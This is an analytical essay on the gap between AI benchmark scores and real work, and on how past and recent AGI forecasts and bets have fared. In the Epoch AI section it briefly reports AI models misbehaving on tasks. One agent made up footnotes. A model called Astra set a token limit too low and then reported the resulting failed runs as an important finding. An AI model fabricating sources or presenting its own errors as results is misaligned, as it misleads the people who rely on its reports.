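| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Much that it doesn't need | Only what the task needs |
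| Who grades | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI checks a list of facts | Experts compare AI and human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Task length can't fully explain the difference, because the two-hour tasks of APEX-Agents were much harder for AI than the seven-hour tasks of GDPval. The kind of output probably matters more. A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quotation for a hospital supplier's customer, using a spreadsheet and some web research, and language models are good at that. A project in the Remote Labor Index might require a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, and language models are much weaker with images and sound than with text.

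The harness also lowered scores on the Remote Labor Index. In the first tests, each model had an hour to do work that took people days, on a computer without much of the usual software. Programs such as Photoshop don't run on the test machines, so models have to use free substitutes. The benchmark's developers later allowed more time and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%.

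GDPval has the opposite bias. Its instructions include everything the worker needs, the requirements don't change partway through, and a tie counts as a success. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. A few tasks ask for forecasts of periods that are now over, so a model with web access can look up what happened. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy, because AI will matter far more in some fields than in others. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first across the fields they chose but call it bad at software engineering.

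Neither number measures the share of jobs AI can do. Brand and Burnham think even a perfect score would lead people to delegate and check more work, rather than make whole professions disappear. I trust the Remote Labor Index somewhat more as a guide to real jobs because real clients wrote the briefs, but it covers a small part of the economy where AI is weakest.

### The claim that 95% of company projects fail

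In August 2025, less than two weeks after GPT-5 came out, newspapers reported that 95% of companies' AI projects had failed. The number came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. The report stated that companies had spent $30 to 40 billion on generative AI and that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return".

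The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 5% comes from a chart of companies' progress with AI tools built for a specific task. Of the organisations covered, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one and 5% had successfully put one into use. The report counted a tool as successful only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

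So the other 95% includes the 40% of organisations that had never looked into such a tool and another 40% that had looked but not tried one. Of the 20% that ran a trial, a quarter succeeded. A 75% failure rate is poor, but new business software often fails, and the rate is well below 95%. A tool that saved a modest amount of money would also have fallen short of "marked and lasting", although its return was not zero.

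The same chart showed 40% of organisations successfully using general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the report found that employees at about 90% of the companies used personal AI accounts for work. Critics also pointed out that the sample was small and not random, and that the report recommended AI systems that learn and connect to one another, which is roughly what NANDA works on.

The opposite claim also has weaknesses. In a survey of about 800 business leaders that the Wharton School published that October, around three-quarters reported a positive return on generative AI. But those leaders had approved the spending, and METR's trial gives reason to doubt such impressions. Neither survey measured profits with and without AI, so the share of company projects that pay off remains unknown.

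### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested the models on its own staff's work. Its first attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), set three tasks in February, and the models failed all of them. Claude wrote an article with so many small errors that the human author preferred to start again. ChatGPT's agent copied a finished article into the newsletter's website but made up the footnotes.

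In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a larger test. Six models tried 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research report and planning an experiment. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

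Every piece would have been sent back for revision or thrown out if an employee had submitted it, and the models tended to meet the easier requirements, so the 65% figure does not mean that 65% of the work was done. In one task, Astra had to run a trial experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then reported those failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

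Hong tested the next generation of models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

Epoch AI is one small research organisation, and it judged its own kind of work by its own standards. Real employees also get a second attempt. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and staff now use AI for part of that step. AI will keep falling short on a test that drops whatever it has mastered, however much it improves, so the removed task is as informative as the ones that stayed in.

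### Where the gap comes from

Memorization explains some of the gap between benchmark scores and results in real work. GPT-4, for example, solved old programming puzzles but not recent ones. Private test sets reduce this problem. Memorization can't explain much of the failure on Epoch AI's tasks, where scores weren't inflated.

Benchmarks also contain mostly work that is easy to check, because grading thousands of answers cheaply requires a right answer or a test that a program can run. The same property makes a task suitable for reinforcement learning, so the companies train their models hardest on the kind of work that benchmarks measure best, even if they never look at a test question. In Hong's tests the models did better at coding and data analysis than at choosing what to investigate or judging what a chart should leave out.

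Long jobs add a problem of reliability. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job. The chance of finishing n steps is

P = 0.99ⁿ.

If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, and any error ruins the job, it will complete 90% of 10-step jobs, 50% of 69-step jobs, 37% of 100-step jobs and less than 1% of 500-step jobs. This agent would score 99% on a test of single steps, but an employer who gave it a day's work of several hundred steps would find it almost useless. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% would raise its success rate on 100-step jobs from 37% to 90%, but raise its score on the single-step test by less than one point.

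The same improvement can come from catching mistakes. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the result is again 90%. Programs come with tests that flag many errors, which is probably a large part of why coding agents took off before other kinds. Nothing flagged Astra's low token limit. The formula is too pessimistic for real work, however, because it treats every step as independent, with the same chance of failure. GPT-5 succeeded every time on some of METR's longer tasks and failed every time on others, so success depends largely on whether a model can do a particular kind of task at all.

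Real work also depends on knowledge that the instructions leave out. The METR programmers knew why their projects' code looked the way it did, but the AI did not. GDPval doesn't test this difficulty because it supplies all the relevant material, while APEX-Agents tests a little of it by adding irrelevant files. Epoch AI gave a model a new employee's documents, but these don't include what an employee learns in the first few months by asking colleagues.

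Slow adoption, which has little to do with what the models can do, accounts for part of the gap between benchmark scores and effects on the wider economy. Epoch AI found in its polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. Someone then has to check the result and fit it in with the rest, and companies take years to rearrange work around a new tool. Slow adoption can't explain the failures in METR's or Epoch AI's tests, where people did hand the work over to the models.

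### A growing chasm, or a closing one

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan built a broader argument on this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results can be verified and open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations, more than the models' abilities, to determine how fast things change. That autumn's mathematics fits their view well, since AI was proving famous conjectures in the same weeks that it could not produce a research plan Epoch AI would accept.

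The same studies also provide some evidence that the gap is closing. The best score on GDPval rose from just under half to 74% in five months. Programmers who returned for METR's second trial were perhaps 18% faster with AI, after being 19% slower in the first. Among the rejected changes in the merge study, a newer Claude model's more often had only untidy code, whereas its predecessor's had failed the tests. Hong and colleagues expect more and more tasks to cross the threshold that chart-making has crossed, after which people will stop doing them. This evidence has weaknesses, since METR distrusts its second trial and GDPval's tasks are unusually tidy. Scores on the Remote Labor Index had hardly changed by mid-2026.

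The two positions are less opposed than they sound. If AI goes from 50% to 95% on checkable tasks and from 5% to 30% on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 45 points to 65 even though open-ended performance improves sixfold. Once AI has nothing left to gain on checkable tasks, the gap can only shrink. For an employer, the size of the gap matters less than whether a particular piece of work can be used without somebody redoing it. By that standard, the gap has been closing one task at a time, and by October 2026 the only task at Epoch AI that had met it was a single chart.

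## How forecasts and bets about AGI have turned out

A forecast of AGI gives the date when people such as Epoch AI's staff could hand over nearly all their work to AI. By October 2026, they could hand over the task of making a single chart. Researchers have been predicting such dates since the 1950s, and enough of the dates have passed to check many of the forecasts.

### Dates that have passed

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

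In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced such quotations to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate this one, because Simon also expected humans to keep many jobs. Simon was relying on comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything should do the jobs where the gap is smallest. His economic forecast was therefore milder than the quotation suggests, but his technical forecast was wrong, since in 1980 no machine could clean a hotel room or hold a conversation.

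Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. People more often cite a 1970 article in Life magazine that quotes him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and Muehlhauser found good reasons to believe him, including that the reporter called Alan Turing "Ronald". The 1967 forecast is better evidence because Minsky wrote it himself, and it was also wrong.

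The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science around 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Unless the chatbots of 2022 count as such machines, nearly three in five were wrong to expect them within 50 years.

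Elon Musk's forecasts have much shorter deadlines. In 2024 he said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly grading of public forecasts, Taylor marked this as mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and if not, "next year for sure". The end of 2026 is less than four weeks away.

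### Always fifteen to twenty-five years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. The most common prediction, from experts and non-experts alike, was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which supports the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. The data did not support another joke, that people predict AI will arrive just before they die.

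Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, a finding that came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that they had misread one of the columns. It recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, and they had taken it to show whether the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others were therefore on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

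| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data is limited, but the groups clearly differ. The difference doesn't show which group knows more, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

Twenty years is a convenient forecast for AGI because it is close enough to interest funders and too far off for anyone to check soon. But the habit of saying "twenty years" doesn't make every such forecast wrong. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who predicted in 2010 that it was twenty years away will have been right, whatever their reasons.

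### What the surveys and the crowds expected

Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has since surveyed large numbers of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, compares the results. The median date for "high-level machine intelligence" moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's release. The median for "full automation of labor" moved from 2164 to 2116.

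The 69-year gap between the two 2023 dates is hard to explain. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation as the point when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the second date should be little later than the first. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires companies to put the machines to use, but the definition requires only that the machines *could* be built. More likely, respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to the wording. Different ways of asking about the same milestone shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the forecast changed between 2022 and 2023.

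On Metaculus, a website where members of the public post and update probabilities, forecasts for AGI fell further, from about fifty years away to about five by 2025. The site's AGI questions list the tests an AI would have to pass, so the forecasters were at least predicting the same thing.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the field was pessimistic in October 2025, when people found agents unreliable and remembered GPT-5 as a flop. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, made an episode explaining why experts now expected AGI later. Before the episode came out, programmers had discovered Claude Opus 4.5, and he calls it perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". By July 2026 he had brought his own estimate forward by about a year, and thought this typical of people who follow the field closely. The pessimism had little to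 do with measured progress, since GPT-5 was on trend and the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its faster, post-2024 rate throughout.

A broader panel gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on other questions. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

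News stories tend to quote only the 2050 date, which assumes that AGI arrives this century. On that assumption, the experts gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2050 and a 75% chance before 2065. But they also gave a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century. With that included, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which is around 2057.

The same panel underestimated near-term progress. Its experts forecast that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier study in which both groups also underestimated progress on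 three benchmarks, including MMLU. Forecasts for 2050 could still be right, since doing well on benchmarks may not lead to doing whole jobs. But forecasters who repeatedly underestimate progress should probably move their long-range dates earlier too.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In this detailed scenario, a fictional company automates its own programming at the start of 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of the year.

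Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 when *AI 2027* was published, though many readers took the title as the group's prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-writer explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and that changing the date would have been annoying. The rest of the team had later medians, and the co-writer suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, around the 80th percentile. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague stories are more likely to be true but detailed ones are more useful to think through, and that the group had accepted this trade-off.

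The scenario was detailed enough to check. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. The average rises to 75% if all fifteen predictions, seven of which concerned computing power, count equally. Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up, such as coding agents that impressed people in demonstrations but bungled things in practice.

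If events move at a fraction r of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario places m months after publication arrives after m/r months. In the scenario, programming becomes automatic about 21 months after April 2025, so at 65% of that pace it would take about 32 months, until December 2027. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project said 2028, because it also expected growth in computing power to slow.

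Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, mainly because it assumed less help from AI along the way. Kokotajlo's median became late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the group as "backpedaling" from a forecast that coding would probably be fully automated by 2027, although Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before the scenario came out. About three months after the new model was published, and after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030.

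The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August 2026, raised the estimated pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. It also listed forecasts that had missed, including that China would merge its AI companies into one national project. The group said its biggest error was on public opinion, where the share of Americans naming AI as a top issue had not risen as forecast.

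That update contains a simple formula that shows how fragile such dates are. Let u be the "uplift", the number of times faster that AI makes a company's programmers. Suppose that u − 1 doubles every d months, and that coding is fully automated when the uplift reaches U. The wait is

t = d · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's estimates of u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20 give about 21 months, or the spring of 2028. But nobody has reliably measured u, the speedup from AI. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4, which gives the autumn of 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lowest result from METR's second trial, as a floor, which gives the spring of 2030. The employees' figure deserves the least trust, because METR's first trial showed that programmers can believe AI speeds them up while it slows them down.

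By November the group had shortened its dates again. Its latest update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Since August, however, its forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

### Ajeya Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

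Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published unusually clear forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She named five things AI could not yet do but that she thought 80% likely by the end of the year, and five harder ones she thought 20% likely. In August she scored all ten with help from Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Kind of task | 80% forecast | By mid-August | 20% forecast | By mid-August |
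|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Yes | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | No |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | No |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet, but on track | Make a ten-minute film that could pass at a festival | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably | Make an excellent, much longer one | No |
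| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a top journal | In spirit |

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts, so that things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Cotra should therefore expect four of her five 80% predictions and one of her five 20% predictions to come true by the end of the year. A forecaster whose five 80% predictions all came true every year would be underconfident, and should have given probabilities closer to 100%.

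By mid-August, with four and a half months left, the forecaster had four of the five successes she expected by the end of the forecast period, counting "probably" and "in spirit" as successes. About 60% of the period had passed, so she would have expected about three by then if milestones arrived evenly. Four is a third more than that, and she estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

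Ten forecasts are too few to prove much. A forecaster whose "80%" predictions come true only 60% of the time would still get at least four out of five right about a third of the time. Several verdicts are also matters of judgement. The verdict on the paper was doubtful because people told Cotra that the AI could find a proof but not explain it well enough for a journal. That autumn's proofs have since removed any doubt about the mathematics. She also admits that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which favours AI. She found AI nowhere near able to organise a wedding, which involves dealing with caterers who don't reply.

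In January, Cotra expected the longest AI time horizon to reach 24 hours by December. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast was already much too low and that 100 hours was more likely. No one can tell which forecast was closer, because METR's tasks don't give reliable results above 16 hours. She also expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise 15 points over the year, from 154 to 169. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, so the index had risen 20 points with seven weeks left.

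She estimated a 10% chance that AI would be able to take over nearly all AI research by the end of 2026. This has not happened, the outcome she considered 90% likely.

### The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage agreed on what would count as strong evidence for AGI and bet on whether AI would get there by the end of 2027. Brundage, who had just left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things:

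1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it accurately.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
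6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must complete items 7 to 9 with little or no human involvement. The last item originally covered any proof, but after mathematicians objected, the two men settled on 20 papers from different areas, all of which the AI must convert correctly.

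If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. Taking these stakes at face value, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. Both men stressed that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not Marcus's. They have also promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet decides only who chooses the charity.

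At the end of 2025 Taylor judged that AI could perhaps manage the novel but not four of the ten, which was consistent with Marcus's prediction of no more than four by then. Events in 2026 favor Brundage. Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, and Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. AI systems also produced famous proofs and computer-checked versions of them. These bear on the last two items, although judges would have to decide whether a proof in pure mathematics is a "Nobel-calibre" scientific discovery.

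Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the ten tasks, and the most likely failures are the prize-winning books and screenplays. If AI fails at both, it must succeed at all eight of the others. Even with an independent 90% chance at each, that happens only 43% of the time, and to reach 91% overall it would need almost 99% at each. His real chances are somewhat better, since a model good enough for one task will probably help with the next. The rules also help him, because a task counts if the judges think AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. Still, Marcus looks like the favourite, mostly because of items 7 and 8.

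### Estimates at the end of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years and is "updating nearer and nearer", The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. In 2025 Taylor had recorded him as saying three to five years. Both forecasts point to roughly 2028 to 2030, so his date has held steady, while Musk's has moved back a year at a time. Hassabis also sets a higher bar for AGI than most, including that it could have discovered relativity from what Einstein knew.

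His co-founder Shane Legg has the longest checkable record of anyone who still works on the problem. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, Legg gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028. By this he means roughly an AI that can do the thinking an ordinary person can. Legg used to publish a forecast every December, and *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) quotes the last one, a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. In such a distribution, with years counted from the date of the forecast, the median is

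(mean² × mode)^(1/3).

At the end of 2011, Shane Legg forecast the arrival of AGI with a log-normal distribution whose mean was 17 years away and whose mode was 14. That puts the median about 16 years away, in late 2027. The best neural networks were then struggling to tell cats from dogs, and he has barely changed his forecast since. If he is right, it will be one of the most impressive forecasts in the field. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, his median will have been too early.

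Wiblin would not be shocked if AI took over AI research in 2027, and he thinks 2028 is plausible and the mid-2030s quite possible. AI companies train their models mostly on work that a program can check, and outsiders don't know how much that training improves anything else. He gives the example of a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs had an AI manage. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. In two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

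A claim to have built AGI is much easier to forecast than AGI itself. In 2025, the journalist Kevin Roose wrote that at least one company would make such a claim, probably in 2026 or 2027. His prediction came true when OpenAI's president made the claim, as a personal opinion, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

### How enthusiasts and sceptics go wrong

Enthusiasts mostly get dates wrong, but their recent errors have been smaller. Simon's chess forecast was off by thirty years, while two forecasts for 2025 were off by months. Early that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Taylor marked this as false. By mid-2026, about nine months after his deadline, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80% of its own merged code, still short of his forecast. Taylor also graded a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's reasoning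 models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026.

Sceptics mostly get capabilities wrong. In July 2026 Wiblin, who is only partly a sceptic, said that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected had not come, "at least not yet", but it came within weeks. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu once offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones, including a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, would be reached by the start of 2026. By February 2025, traders in Manifold's prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance.

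The comparison is a little unfair to the enthusiasts, because a forecast for next year can be proved wrong in a year. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once said that killer robots might be hundreds of years away, and only their arrival could prove him wrong any time soon. Taylor also points out that people who make predictions about next year tend to be the ones who expect something impressive. Marcus deserves some credit for making short-range forecasts that could have failed.

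Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been wrong in both directions. One enthusiast in Taylor's collection expected a Chinese agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months of 2025, which did not happen. Revenue, however, has exceeded almost everyone's forecast. In a survey of hundreds of people about 2025, the median forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents roughly as junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Cotra also underestimated revenue. She expected the leading companies' annualized revenue to reach $17 billion by December 2025, and it reached $30.5 billion, though she suspects that the starting figure she was given was too low.

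People who had underestimated the growth could then overestimate it by extrapolating. In July, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue had been growing at 8,400% a year, and that at this rate it would match the output of the whole world in early 2028. He meant this to show how extreme the trend was, and did not expect it to last. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up 47% in three months, according to a filing that Fortune reported in November. At that pace, revenue would grow nearly fivefold in a year, far below the 85-fold rate Wiblin had calculated.

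## Explanations for the disappointment, tested against the cases

Forecasters pushed their AGI dates back in the autumn of 2025 while AI was improving on schedule, so the models' performance alone can't explain the disappointment. People have blamed slowing progress, releases that came too close together, inflated promises, badly run products, gains that few users notice, and critics who profit from bad news. Each explanation predicts disappointment in different cases.

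### Slower progress

If AI disappoints because progress slows, complaints should be loudest when systems are improving least. Machine translation fits this explanation well, because ALPAC condemned it after a decade of poor results.

The recent cases fit this explanation badly. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the models that set records on its Capabilities Index without long reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the reasoning models that set records from September 2024 to June 2026. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second 14. GPT-5 scored 150, and the second line was at 150.07 on the day it came out. The data used to fit that line include GPT-5, so the match shows that GPT-5 was an ordinary step, but not that anyone could have predicted its score.

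The size of the speed-up depends on the method. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures and tested which curve best predicted the scores of later models. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. It was constant on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code with no outside tools.

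More frequent releases can make a line of records look steeper than it is. The researchers got the same result when they joined the records with straight lines, which removes this effect. A more serious doubt is that the three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. This gives some support to Newport's complaint that the gains had become narrower.

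The index rose most slowly when people were most excited. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. The margins of error are several points wide, so the real gain may have been larger. During that year, an open letter called for a six-month pause in frontier AI research. In November 2024, newspapers began reporting that AI progress had stalled, two months after the index had started rising faster.

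Some of the evidence for a slowdown came from tests on which scores could not rise much further. A New Scientist article said that GPT-5's gains on many benchmarks were smaller than GPT-4's. Its writer gave Obsolete the examples of MMLU, which GPT-4 had nearly saturated, and HumanEval, a coding test on which GPT-3 solved nothing, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. GPT-4 gained 67 points on HumanEval and GPT-5 gained 26. But the share of problems the models failed fell from 100% to 33% to 6.6%, so GPT-4 cut failures to a third of GPT-3's level and GPT-5 cut them to a fifth of GPT-4's.

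Newport's claim that pretraining larger models brought smaller returns after GPT-4 fits the reports about Orion, but it doesn't show that AI progress as a whole slowed.

### Smaller steps

The computer scientist David Bader told Krietzberg that improvements were slowing and were "not as dramatic as those first couple of releases". He was right that the steps had shrunk, but the size of a step depends on the time between releases. On a scale where scores rise steadily by 14 points a year, a model released two months after the last one gains about 2.3 points (14 × 2/12), and one released two years after gains 28.

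GPT-4's score went unbeaten for 50 weeks, but between September 2024 and June 2026 a new model broke the record every 53 days on average, by about 2.2 points each time. Steps that small are hard to detect. For example, o3-pro held the record before GPT-5, and the 90% margin of error for its score runs from 146.0 to 151.3, which includes GPT-5's score.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores for the first four models. The last row comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results arrive, and by November its score for Astra was 169 instead of Lee's 166.

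| Release | Against the best model already out | Against the older model in its line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | −5.0 (o1) | +11.4 (GPT-4, 23 months older) |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | −11.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | +4.1 (Llama 3.1, 8 months older) |
| o3, April 2025 | +2.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | +4.4 (o1, 4 months older) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | +2.5 (o3-pro) | +23.8 (GPT-4, 29 months older) |
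| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | +2 (Claude Fable 5.1) | +16 (GPT-5, 13 months older) |

GPT-5 looks like a trivial improvement in one column and an enormous one in the other. Llama 4 looks poor in both, since it gained 4 points in eight months, when a rate of 14 points a year should have brought about 10. GPT-4.5 was on the old trend of 6 points a year, the norm until reasoning models arrived five months before its release.

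People also forget quickly what older models were like. The developer Kieran Klassen, quoted by Futurism, said GPT-5 was very good but seemed like something OpenAI would have released a year earlier. But GPT-5 scored 20 points above the August 2024 record of 130 on the index. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a programmer recalls the yearly film show at a computer graphics conference, where a torchlit adventurer looked astonishingly real one year and cartoonish the next, after someone had worked out how hair moves. He thinks the same happens with AI models, because nobody notices what a model lacks until a better one has it.

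Frequent releases can't explain the older cases. Nobody compared Watson for Oncology, for example, with a version from two months earlier. Frequent releases also don't explain the reception of GPT-6.2 Astra, which improved on its predecessor by more than the trend predicted but got far worse reviews.

### A whole number in the name

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each brought an obvious change. According to Understanding AI, that record was the only reason GPT-5 disappointed, and OpenAI had done nothing in particular to hype it. The Death Star picture makes the claim about hype hard to accept, but the record did matter. The Center for AI Safety observed that people had been using "GPT-5" since 2023 as a stand-in for whatever the next generation of AI would be, and no actual product could match every guess.

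The name GPT-5 invited a comparison with GPT-4, but most reviewers were already using o3. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points higher than GPT-4, but OpenAI had already achieved 21.3 points of that gain, about nine-tenths, by the time it released o3-pro. If OpenAI had called o1 GPT-5, GPT-5 would have scored about 13 points higher than the previous month's GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 Pro gained 3.2 points on GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026, more than GPT-5 gained on o3-pro, but people expect less from a release that only changes the decimal.

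A new whole version number doesn't guarantee disappointment. GPT-6 Astra had one, and its first reviews were much more favorable, partly because its mathematics and its scores on unfamiliar games were plainly new. GPT-6.2 Astra had no new whole number and got worse reviews than either.

### Promises for money and attention

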